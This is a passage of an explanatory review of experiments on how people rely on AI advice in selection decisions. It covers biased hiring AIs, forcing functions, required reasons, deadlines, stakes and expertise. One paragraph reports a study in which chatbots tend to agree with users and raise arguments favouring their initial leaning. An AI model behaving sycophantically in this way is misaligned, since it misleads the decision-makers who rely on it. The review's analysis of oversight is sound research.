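The full report supports both statements, but the first describes what happened better. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. They would have reached 55 per cent by following the AI in one choice out of ten and tossing a coin for the other nine. The figure was about the same for both AIs, so people were equally likely to follow either, but they mostly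 ignored both. In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice from algorithms, rather than automation bias.

The 2024 summary adds that when people ignored the advice, they did so in line with their own discriminatory preferences, but the evidence for this is weaker. The preferences participants had stated beforehand helped predict their choices, but these preferences influenced people without AI about as much as people with either AI.

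The advice had a small effect even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics. Participants without AI slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI, male participants favoured men. The discriminatory AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

Participants earned less by ignoring the AI's advice, so those who wanted to avoid discrimination had a small financial reason to follow the discriminatory AI anyway. Human resources professionals with that AI chose applicants who had done 59.9 sums on average, while the applicants it recommended had done 64.8. The fair AI's recommended applicants had done 61.2. At four points per sum and 4.3 cents per point, following the discriminatory AI would have added about €0.84 to an average payment of roughly €6.

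### Noticing without objecting

Participants rated the discriminatory AI as no less fair than the fair one, although they had read how it worked. Some may not have taken this in, but many may have understood it and seen nothing wrong. Before showing participants any advice, the researchers asked how important each characteristic was to them. Only 17 per cent called gender irrelevant, and only 10 per cent called nationality irrelevant. Someone who already considers nationality relevant may find an AI fair because it considers nationality too.

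The researchers also interviewed 13 participants who volunteered. Some said they would follow a biased recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One asked, "Whose perspective are we taking? The candidate or the bank?" Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether decisions made with its help had turned out well. These interviews can't show how common such views are, but they suggest that teaching people to spot bias won't be enough if those people believe their employer wants the bias.

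Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants saying they had relied on the AI and actually following its recommendations.

### Why the results differ

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 528 US adults, not chosen for hiring experience | 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany |
| Candidates | Invented, with similar qualifications | Real, with visible differences |
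| Task | Choose three of five résumés in four minutes | Choose between two short profiles, 12 times |
| Stakes | Same payment whatever they chose | Payment depended on the chosen applicant |
| Warning about bias | No | Yes |

Each experiment is realistic in ways the other isn't. Wilson and colleagues used résumés, a time limit and several candidates at once, much as in ordinary screening, but no one's income depended on the choice. Gaudeul and colleagues had professionals, real applicants and real (if small) payments, but they described each applicant with only six facts, including income, and few employers hire on that basis. Interviewees said they would have wanted a résumé, and they doubted an AI could judge an interview.

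Professionals who knew that their AI was fair followed its advice no more often, so the warning can't explain why the professionals made so little use of it. A likelier reason is that they already had views of their own. They had just stated which characteristics mattered to them, and the researchers showed them a summary before they began. This may have worked like the first grades in the Ghana experiment, which evaluators gave before they saw GPT-4's. The applicants also differed in ways that the professionals cared about. Wilson's participants had little to distinguish the four qualified candidates, so a green tick could easily decide their choice.

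The professionals' independence doesn't show that they thought carefully either. In both sectors, professionals without AI chose applicants who did no better than applicants picked at random. Someone who clicked through the 12 pairs without reading them would also have agreed with the AI about half the time.

### Does following the advice mean not thinking?

The experiment can't establish from participants' choices that those who follow biased recommendations have stopped thinking, though the title *No Thoughts Just AI* implies it. A participant might read all four qualified résumés closely and find them equally good, as the researchers intended. She still has to leave one out. If she interviews the two candidates with green ticks and one of the others, she loses nothing in quality, and the AI's recommendations might reflect information she doesn't have. She could therefore make the same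 choice as a participant who never opened a résumé.

The bias was also hard to see from a single trial. If a fair AI recommended two of four equally good candidates at random, both would come from the same group a third of the time (two of the six possible pairs). This is the "severe" pattern, and each participant saw severe bias only once. A fair AI would favour White candidates in this way twice in a row only 1 time in 36, so a recruiter who handles many vacancies could notice the pattern, but only if she looked back over earlier recommendations.

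There is some evidence that participants were reading. With severe bias, the AI put a tick beside two candidates and a cross beside the other three, including the unqualified one. Someone who accepted both ticks and chose a third candidate at random from those with crosses would have picked the unqualified candidate a third of the time. Across all trials, with and without AI, participants picked that candidate in only 15 per cent (345 of 2,300). Wilson and colleagues left those trials out of their analysis, so the 90 per cent comes only from trials in which participants avoided the one clearly bad choice.

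However, participants could read the résumés without examining the advice. A participant who saw that four candidates were equally good, and that both ticks had gone to the same racial group, had a reason to ask why. She could have ignored the ticks without penalty, but most people used them to choose whom to leave out. That may be a sensible way to break one tie, but when thousands of recruiters break ties with the same biased tool, the same applicants are repeatedly left out.

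A stronger experiment would give people a reason to reject the AI's advice even if they hadn't noticed a pattern in it. In some trials, the researchers could make both of the qualified candidates the AI rejects clearly better than the two it recommends. If participants left out one of the rejected pair 90 per cent of the time when all four were equally good, but only 20 per cent of the time when the rejected pair were better, they would be using the AI to break ties. If the figure stayed near 90 per cent, they would be following the AI without comparing the candidates. The researchers would also need to run the same trials with neutral advice, to check that people can recognise the better candidates. Afterwards, they could ask participants whether the recommended candidates had anything in common.

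## Do critiques, questions and forced pauses make people think harder?

Larger experiments support part of what the 24-person study suggested. People accept fewer of an AI system's mistakes when they have to do something before taking its advice, such as making their own choice, waiting or writing down a reason. However, the clearest evidence comes from experiments on meal planning and student writing, not choosing candidates. Only one of the larger selection experiments tested AI criticism by itself, and it did not measure whether people chose better.

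### Five ways to interrupt quick agreement

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a rule of thumb about how good an AI is and apply it to everything it recommends, rarely analysing each recommendation. Explanations may not help, because people can take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. The remedy tested in the study comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors stop before they settle on a diagnosis. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they make people reason before they see or accept advice.

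In the youth fund, a critique and four stronger kinds of interruption might look like this:

| Method | What the programme officer experiences | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Critique beside the suggestion | A note warns that "community reach" favours large charities | She gets an objection she may not have thought of |
| Question in place of an answer | The tool asks which proposals "community reach" would treat unfairly | She has nothing to accept, so she has to find an answer |
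| Required first judgment | She scores a proposal before the AI's score appears | A disagreement shows her where to look again |
| Delay | The AI's score appears after 30 seconds | She has time to form her own view |
| Prompt to examine assumptions | She states what the AI took for granted when it chose a criterion | She gets a specific claim to check |

The officer can skip a critique or let a forced pause go by without thinking about the decision, but she has to enter a required first judgment, even if it's a careless one. An assistant can also ask questions instead of giving answers. The one in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), for example, asks students to compare options against stated criteria but doesn't make the decision for them.

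Designers have to prompt a chatbot for criticism, because chatbots tend to agree with the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. An officer who asks a chatbot to assess her shortlist may get mostly reasons to keep it.

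### Waiting, deciding first or asking for advice

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing methods on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, and identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

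Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately, and one version added a note whenever the AI was unsure. In the forcing conditions, participants had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the advice, depending on the condition. Others had no AI. Each participant worked in two conditions.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
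| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 per cent. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice at once scored 41 points lower than people without AI, and forcing narrowed that gap by only 19 points.

Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. For the questions it got right, the averages imply that people answered roughly 72 per cent correctly when they saw the advice at once, and roughly 67 per cent with forcing. This suggests that forcing made people slightly more likely to reject good advice as well as bad. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether making a first judgment works better than a delay.

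Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted a system less did better when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable it is. The lower trust could also be a result of doing better, since people who catch a system's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

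The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing benefited the high group more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2 to 11 per cent in the high group and from 3 to 6 per cent in the low group. Only the first increase was significant. But on the simpler task of picking the right ingredient, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent, so the evidence that forcing widens the gap between them is weak. It was also the high group that trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

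### Looking for the assumptions in a plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared forcing methods for a newer kind of AI output, in which the system lays out a plan and then produces a long draft from it. Their 214 online participants did five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. In three of the tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants saw the plan and the draft, and then did one of the following before giving their final feedback:

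- an assumptions exercise, in which they chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed, either by picking an AI-written option or in their own words
- a what-if exercise, in which they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed
- both exercises
- no exercise

The researchers counted people as overreliant if their written feedback accepted a flawed plan or draft. Overreliance was lowest after the assumptions exercise and highest after the what-if exercise, and the difference was significant (p = 0.008). But neither exercise differed significantly from no exercise, so this comparison doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance".

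A second analysis, in the paper's appendix, appears to contradict the first. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it puts accuracy at 33 per cent with the assumptions exercise, 52 per cent with no exercise and 58 per cent with the what-if exercise, yet Ghosh and colleagues call the two analyses consistent. They may have accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, because the order of the four conditions is the exact reverse of that in the first analysis, and the difference between flawed and sound tasks is also reversed. With the codes swapped back, accuracy would be highest with the assumptions exercise, at 67 per cent, compared with 48 per cent with no exercise and 42 per cent with the what-if exercise. Even then, the appendix gives two very different p-values (0.002 and 0.33) for the comparison between the assumptions exercise and no exercise.

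The groups may also have differed in patience. The researchers assigned people to conditions in rotation, but only 45 finished with the assumptions exercise, compared with 60 who had no exercise. If impatient people dropped out, those who stayed may have been more careful to begin with. (The exercise itself may not have driven them away, since 59 people finished with both exercises.)

Participants' own impressions did not match their performance. Their self-reported critical thinking did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.61). People who did both exercises found them more helpful than people who did only one, but were not significantly less overreliant on the AI.

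The researchers also interviewed 12 other people, who thought aloud as they worked with each exercise and without one. Seven said the assumptions exercise best supported critical thinking, five chose the what-if exercise, and none chose working without an exercise. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. The assumptions exercise led them to a step where the AI seemed to rely on information the task hadn't provided. Both exercises also led people to go back to source documents and to parts of the plan they had skipped. This may be the exercises' most useful effect, because people can't notice a missing step in a plan they haven't read.

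### Asking people to write down why

The most convincing evidence for interrupting people comes from a writing class. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short proposal for a data analysis and gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant source of data. The 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and a randomly assigned group also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

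Students who had to give reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent among students who did not. They accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86 against 81 per cent), though this difference could be due to chance. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions was therefore 45 points for students who had to give reasons and 16 points for the others. If the requirement had only made students more inclined to reject suggestions, they would have rejected more of the sound ones too. By this measure, it made them better at telling good advice from bad. The forcing methods in the meal experiment did not clearly do this.

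This was a writing task, but the decisions resemble those of an officer choosing which of an AI's suggested criteria to keep. The students came up with the reasons themselves, whereas GPT-4 supplied them to screeners at MIT Solve.

But many of the reasons had little substance. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding", and one justified accepting a suggestion that contained fictitious references by writing "extra evidence always nice". Some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. Tao and colleagues say that their design shows the effect of requiring reasons but not how it works. Students may have thought more than they wrote, or having to write anything may have slowed them down enough to notice a problem.

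### Arguments and questions without a recommendation

If people lean too heavily on recommendations, an AI could supply only arguments instead. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested this by asking participants to estimate the likelihood that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each individual and were paid more for better estimates. One group could click to see evidence for and against a high income but got no recommendation. Other groups saw the evidence automatically, a recommendation, or both, and a control group had no AI.

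The group that could choose when to see the evidence did not make significantly better estimates, and people engaged with the evidence only superficially. Kornowicz contrasts this with an earlier experiment on house prices by Le and colleagues, in which a similar approach improved decisions. Participants in that experiment saw some evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz's had to ask for it. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

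Designers can instead make people contribute something before they get more help. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes lessons from building two tools that do this. ArtBot discusses paintings and might ask whether knowing that an artist worked during a revolution changes the user's interpretation. Privy helps developers find privacy risks in AI products and phrases possible remedies as questions.

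People often paused to consider their own views, and some said the questions raised points they had not explored. Others were mildly frustrated because they had expected an authoritative interpretation or a finished privacy review. von Davier and colleagues believe that questions based on knowledge of a field work better than a general "Why?", but they describe this as speculation. These observations are useful to designers, but they do not come from a controlled test of one kind of question against another. The original evaluations compared the tools with versions or alternatives that had no AI, and only 12 or 13 people used each tool.

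### Devil's advocates in selection tasks

A devil's advocate argues against the option a group prefers, to test that preference. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model this role in a hiring task. Groups of three strangers chatted online to choose one of three candidates for a university post. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the members had to pool their information to identify the best one.

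The model did not have the candidates' ratings. It followed the conversation and stepped in when it judged that this would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member to speak, or present an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wrote to the whole group in one condition and to each member privately in another.

With either kind of help, 26 of 46 groups (57 per cent) unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (33 per cent) without it. This is encouraging for selection, but it can't be credited to the devil's advocate, because every group with the model could also receive summaries and prompts.

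The result may also be partly due to agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate, whether or not it was the best one. They also sent nearly 60 per cent more messages agreeing on a choice, even though the assistant was partly meant to prevent early agreement. But there is some evidence that discussion improved. Groups that shared one assistant mentioned 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups with private assistants mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet they chose as well as the groups that shared one.

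In a larger experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event, again with information scattered among the members. Groups with a language model as facilitator shared more information, but neither the model nor a human facilitator significantly affected the final choice. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their assistant succeeded because it addressed three problems at once. That is possible, but their groups were also smaller and their task was different. Their estimate of the benefit is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 6.28 times the odds of a correct choice without AI.

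Another experiment tested AI counterarguments more directly but did not measure whether decisions improved. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, had 12 groups of four choose an employee to promote and a contract partner. Three members of each group were "seniors" who could influence the pay of the fourth, a "junior". In one of the two conditions, an AI posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

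With the counterarguments, average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 out of 7, and satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55. Mental workload and how safe people felt speaking up did not change significantly. Participants may have been happier because the discussion was better, but a group can also feel satisfied with a poor choice after answering a few weak objections to it.

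There is even less evidence about people selecting alone. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people screened résumés and made an initial decision about each candidate before seeing the AI's recommendation. Because everyone decided first, the experiment can't show whether doing so improved their choices.

### What the interruptions cost

Interruptions take time. Among students who didn't simply accept everything, the median time for eight decisions was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 seconds without, a difference of about 22 seconds per decision. At that rate, justifying a choice of five criteria would add less than two minutes to an officer's work, but justifying decisions on 300 applicants would add almost two hours. A 30-second delay for each applicant would add two and a half hours. It therefore makes sense to interrupt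 people when they choose criteria, because there are few criteria and a mistake in one affects every candidate.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to help most. The software would have to predict those cases, partly from the AI's uncertainty, so it would miss the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

Permanent warnings take almost no time but are easy to ignore. All the students in the writing experiment saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes, and those who did not have to give reasons still accepted 65 per cent of the flawed suggestions. The note clearly wasn't enough, though it may have helped a little, which the experiment can't show because no group worked without it.

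People may start to ignore critiques in the same way if every suggestion has one. Suppose 10 of 100 suggested criteria are seriously flawed. If all 100 come with a critique, an officer who investigates them will find a serious flaw 10 per cent of the time, and she may reasonably stop investigating. Suppose instead that the tool criticises only the criteria it rates as doubtful, which include 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones. She will then find a serious flaw in 8 of 17 cases, or 47 per cent, which makes the critiques worth reading. But two flawed criteria now have no critique, and she may trust them more because of that.

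People can shift their trust from an AI's suggestion to the critique of it. In Drosos and colleagues' study, people who saw provocations were less likely to say they had considered that the AI might be wrong. Von Davier and colleagues noticed that people new to a field sometimes treated a tool that asked questions as an expert. Even the assumptions exercise offered AI-written answers, so participants could complete it by choosing one AI-written statement about another.

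None of the larger experiments measured whether people follow critiques without checking them. Researchers could test this by attaching mistaken critiques to some sound criteria and counting how many people drop those criteria. If people drop them as readily as they drop flawed criteria with accurate critiques, they are not checking the critiques.

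## How do urgency, importance and expertise change the outcome?

Deadlines can make people accept more of an AI system's mistakes, at least when they see its advice before forming their own view. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the threat of losing money for wrong answers made people slower but hardly more accurate. Experts seem to follow AI advice somewhat less than novices, which helps only when their own judgment is better than the AI's. The evidence on deadlines is the strongest, but none of it comes from an experiment on critiques.

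### What people say and what researchers vary

Suppose the youth fund wants to know whether a deadline makes its officers ignore AI critiques. The only way to show that the deadline itself makes the difference is to choose at random who gets one. If the fund instead compared officers who are busy this month with officers who aren't, the busy ones might also be the most senior. Asking the officers for their opinions wouldn't show the effect either, but it would help the fund decide what to test.

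In the 24-person study, the evidence on urgency, importance and expertise comes only from participants' remarks. Nobody had a deadline, so Drosos and colleagues could only ask people to imagine one. Participant 13 thought provocations might put off someone doing "a quick and dirty job" but would be very useful in a large project. Participant 1 expected people under pressure to avoid an unfamiliar tool and "default back to your own skill set".

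Participant 17 might choose films without much thought but would want to think harder about a more important decision, such as giving someone thousands of pounds. Participant 15 would double-check AI suggestions on work that their boss might see. These are different reasons for care, because a bad grant decision harms a charity even if no boss sees it.

The study used a serious task, choosing charities, and a casual one, choosing films. The serious task was also less familiar, so a difference between the tasks could come from the stakes, the subject or how well people knew it. The shortlists provide no evidence that provocations worked better on the serious task. With provocations, the median similarity between shortlists was 0.17 lower for charities and 0.22 lower for films. With only six people in each group, the 0.05 difference between the tasks means very little.

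Participant 5 appreciated a provocation about past performance because, as a non-expert, they had not considered that new charities may have had no chance to build a record. Participant 9 said provocations could be "just a reflection" of what people already knew. Drosos and colleagues conclude that experts need more detailed and counterintuitive challenges. This is plausible, but no participant had shortlisted charities before, so the study can't show how an experienced grant officer would respond.

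### A difference between two differences

A moderator is a feature of the task or person that changes the size or direction of an effect. To find out whether a deadline moderates the effect of critiques, the fund needs four groups of officers. In this invented example, the figures are the average number of flawed criteria that each officer questions:

| | Without critiques | With critiques | Effect of critiques |
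|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Deadline | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The two effects of critiques, 3 and 1, average 2. The moderating effect of the deadline is the difference between them, 3 − 1 = 2.

Researchers often skip this last subtraction and conclude that the rows differ because the effect is significant in one but not the other. Suppose each effect in the table has a standard error of 1.2. Only the effect of 3 is significant, but the difference between it and the effect of 1 has a standard error of √(1.2² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.7, so chance could easily produce a difference of 2.

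Moderators also take far more people to detect. If N officers are split equally between the four groups and their results have a standard deviation of s, the average result in each group has a variance of 4s² ÷ N. The moderating effect combines four such averages, so its variance is 16s² ÷ N. The average effect of critiques compares one half of the officers with the other half, and its variance is only 4s² ÷ N. Taking square roots gives:

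standard error of the average effect = 2s ÷ √N

standard error of the moderating effect = 4s ÷ √N

Detecting a moderating effect as large as the average effect takes about four times the sample, and detecting one half that size takes about sixteen times, because halving a standard error requires four times as many people. For 80 per cent power, a study needs 156 people to detect an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, about 620 to detect a moderating effect of the same size, and about 2,500 to detect one of 0.225.

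If a deadline eliminated the effect of critiques, the moderating effect would be twice the average effect, and the same sample could detect both. If the deadline only weakened the effect, which seems more likely, detecting the moderating effect would require a larger sample.

### Deadlines

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online participants to act as doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some people saw the recommendation with the puzzle, some only after giving a first answer, some got a mixture, and some had no AI.

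Participants under time pressure saw two timers, one for the whole shift and one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned red when it reached zero, but running over carried no penalty.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. When people saw the AI's advice immediately, the timers did not significantly increase overreliance, defined as giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best. But people who had worked against a timer stayed fast after it disappeared. Drosos and colleagues used separate groups to avoid this kind of carry-over.

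Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 new participants worked a 20-minute shift either with timers throughout or with none. Participants earned 1 point for the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

| | Average score, no timers | Average score, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers |
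|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – | 86 | 44 |
| Advice at once | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

Among people who saw the advice immediately, the timers raised overreliance from 41 to 59 per cent (p = 0.008). People with timers worked nearly twice as fast, and their average score was only 0.03 lower, partly because a second-best medicine still earned half a point. A recruiter with 300 applications might accept that trade-off, but it would harm the applicants the AI misjudged.

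The timers may also have made the AI more useful. Showing its advice immediately raised scores by 0.11 points per puzzle without timers and 0.23 with them, because people without AI did much worse when they hurried. The difference of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that time pressure affects some kinds of AI assistance more than others, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. They took the shortcut described above, relying on the fact that speed and overreliance differed significantly between the kinds of assistance with timers but not without them. Timers raised overreliance by 18 points when advice came at once and by 8 points when it came after a first answer. The 10-point difference between these effects has a 95 per cent interval from about −7 to 27. Making a first judgment may protect people against the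 effects of a deadline, but this experiment was too small to show it.

The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to study a case before giving a first answer and how long they had to give a final one after seeing the AI's advice. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision, while the effect of time before the first answer varied by task. So rushing people after they have seen the advice can make them rely on it less, including when it is right.

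People in a hurry may stay with whatever answer they already have, which would explain much of this. They would start from the AI's recommendation if it arrives first, but keep their own answer if they have already committed to one. Swaroop and colleagues make a similar argument about anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first information one sees.

But two experiments don't fit this. In the alien experiment, overreliance was slightly higher with timers, even among people who had answered first. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a pathology experiment with 560 assessments, half of them under time pressure. Average reliance on the AI rose slightly under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means ignoring its advice and 1 means adopting it fully. Participants' confidence hardly changed (3.65 against 3.63 out of 5), so if they did rely on the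 AI more, they felt no less sure of the result.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that a time limit can make people worse both at accepting good advice and at rejecting bad advice. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's opinion, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The AI was wrong about half the reviews. In one condition, people earned a $0.50 bonus for a right answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without a limit, so they hurried more than they needed to.

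The damage was greatest when ChatGPT had written an explanation for the AI's opinion. With the time limit, people corrected fewer of their own mistakes after good advice and gave up more of their right answers after bad advice (p < 0.01 for each). Together, these results suggest that people became worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith think people relied more heavily on the AI, and one participant said that in the timed cases they "just went with it", but greater deference alone would have led people to correct more of their mistakes.

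Each participant also worked in every pressure condition, in random order. If hurrying persisted as it did in the alien experiment, some of it would have carried over into the untimed reviews and made the effect of the time limit look smaller than it was.

These experiments didn't really test participant 1's prediction that people under pressure go back to their own skills, and none of them supports it. Participants who had an AI couldn't switch it off, whereas an officer with a deadline can close an unfamiliar tool and rank the proposals the way she always has. The selection experiments don't test the prediction either, because the screeners at MIT Solve and the members of the public who chose between résumés had the same time limit in every condition.

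### Money, consequences and having to answer for a choice

A decision can be important because a mistake would cost the selector money or harm someone else, or because she will have to defend the decision. Researchers have mostly studied money, which is the easiest of the three to vary.

In one of Haduong and Smith's conditions, participants still earned $0.50 for a right answer but lost $0.80 for a wrong one. This raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30. Someone guessing at random would lose an average of $0.15 per review instead of gaining $0.25. The researchers expected the threat of a loss to make people use the advice better.

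People threatened with a loss spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer considering the advice, yet their accuracy hardly changed. They also became somewhat more likely to abandon a right answer after wrong advice, both when the AI gave no explanation and when ChatGPT explained its opinion. The threat helped only when the software highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. People then corrected more of their mistakes without becoming easier to mislead.

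Higher stakes may still improve decisions when extra effort can reveal a problem. An officer who spends 40 per cent longer on a budget, for example, can discover that it omits staff costs. People may gain little from extra effort on these reviews, because without help they are barely better than chance at judging them. The high-stakes condition both introduced losses and raised the total at stake, so the experiment can't show which change made people slow down. Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the professionals in the European Commission's experiment could also earn bonuses, but on the same terms in every condition.

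Consequences for other people are harder to study, and none of the selection experiments varied them separately. In the Commission's experiment, the consequences for applicants were the same in every condition, and in the Ghana experiment they changed along with the assistance. A cleaner test would give all participants the same charities and truthfully tell a random half that their shortlist would decide real grants.

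Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied accountability in 2000, using simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Participants held accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions made fewer errors that automation encourages, such as following a wrong instruction when better information was available. The benefit probably depends on what people are accountable for, so an employer who checks only how many applications each recruiter clears in a day shouldn't expect the same result.

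Responsibility can also make decisions worse. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 survey by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz in which the pressure of responsibility overrode managers' logical reasoning and made their reliance on AI less appropriate. However, the survey relied on the managers' own accounts of their behaviour. A possible reason is that people who expect criticism choose what is easiest to defend. An officer can avoid criticism by agreeing with the AI, even when it is wrong, if the director trusts it, or by ignoring it if the director distrusts it.

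In Tao and colleagues' writing experiment, students accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to write down a reason. Having to defend a reason is a stronger demand, but nobody has shown whether an officer who had to present her reasons to a panel would do better still or would just write more carefully.

### Recruiters with more and less experience

Expertise can mean knowledge of the subject, practice in selecting, or familiarity with AI tools, and one person may have only one of these. Someone who ran youth clubs for ten years may never have ranked an application. A recruiter who has read thousands of CVs may know little about engineering. A new graduate may lack both subject knowledge and selection practice but have a good idea of when a language model's output is likely to be made up.

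Researchers can give AI to a random half of the experts and a random half of the novices, which shows whether its effect differs between the two groups. But they can't assign expertise at random, and the groups will also differ in age, pay and motivation, so expertise may not be the reason the effect differs.

Dell'Acqua divided the recruiters by whether they agreed that they had considerable experience in recruiting, and separately by whether they had used AI advice in recruiting before. All had at least a year's experience, so the less experienced were not beginners. They answered these questions after the task, so doing the task could have affected how they rated their own experience. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions without AI and how many percentage points each AI added.

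| | Recruiters | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less recruiting experience | 49 | 69.9% | +0.4 | +2.5 | +16.8 |
| More recruiting experience | 113 | 73.2% | +3.1 | +1.0 | +10.9 |
| Less experience of AI advice | 115 | 71.9% | +1.9 | +2.3 | +14.3 |
| More experience of AI advice | 47 | 72.9% | +4.6 | +0.6 | +7.9 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced recruiters accounted for the benefit of the less accurate AI because they were more likely to think for themselves. The results fit this conclusion and show the same pattern for both kinds of experience. But the four conditions had only about 12 less experienced recruiters each, 49 in total. The tables report results for each experience group separately and include no test of the difference between them.

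Neither AI's effect differed significantly with recruiting experience, according to a rough test based on his standard errors. The 75 per cent AI added 2.7 points more for recruiters with more experience (95 per cent interval about −3 to 9), and the near-perfect AI added 5.9 points less for them (about −13 to 1). The standard error of the 2.7-point difference is 3.1, about twice the 1.5 for the same AI's effect on all recruiters, as expected from the formulas above.

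With the 85 per cent AI, experienced recruiters were slightly more accurate than the others, at 74.2 against 72.4 per cent correct, although Dell'Acqua writes that they performed worse. They gained less from the AI but had started from a higher level. With the near-perfect AI they did fall behind, at 84.1 against 86.7 per cent. That AI was almost always right, so these two figures are also roughly how often each group followed it. Experienced recruiters overrode it about 16 times in 100 and the others about 13 times, so if experience made people more independent, the effect was small.

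The clearest sign of extra effort is the time spent on each application. With the 75 per cent AI, recruiters who had used AI advice before spent 16 seconds longer per application than similar recruiters without AI, while those who had never used it spent 7 seconds longer. This difference could also be due to chance.

### Experts and students at MIT Solve

Lane and colleagues compared 72 experts with 156 students and recent graduates, counting anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of subject knowledge, practice in judging entries and familiarity with this competition.

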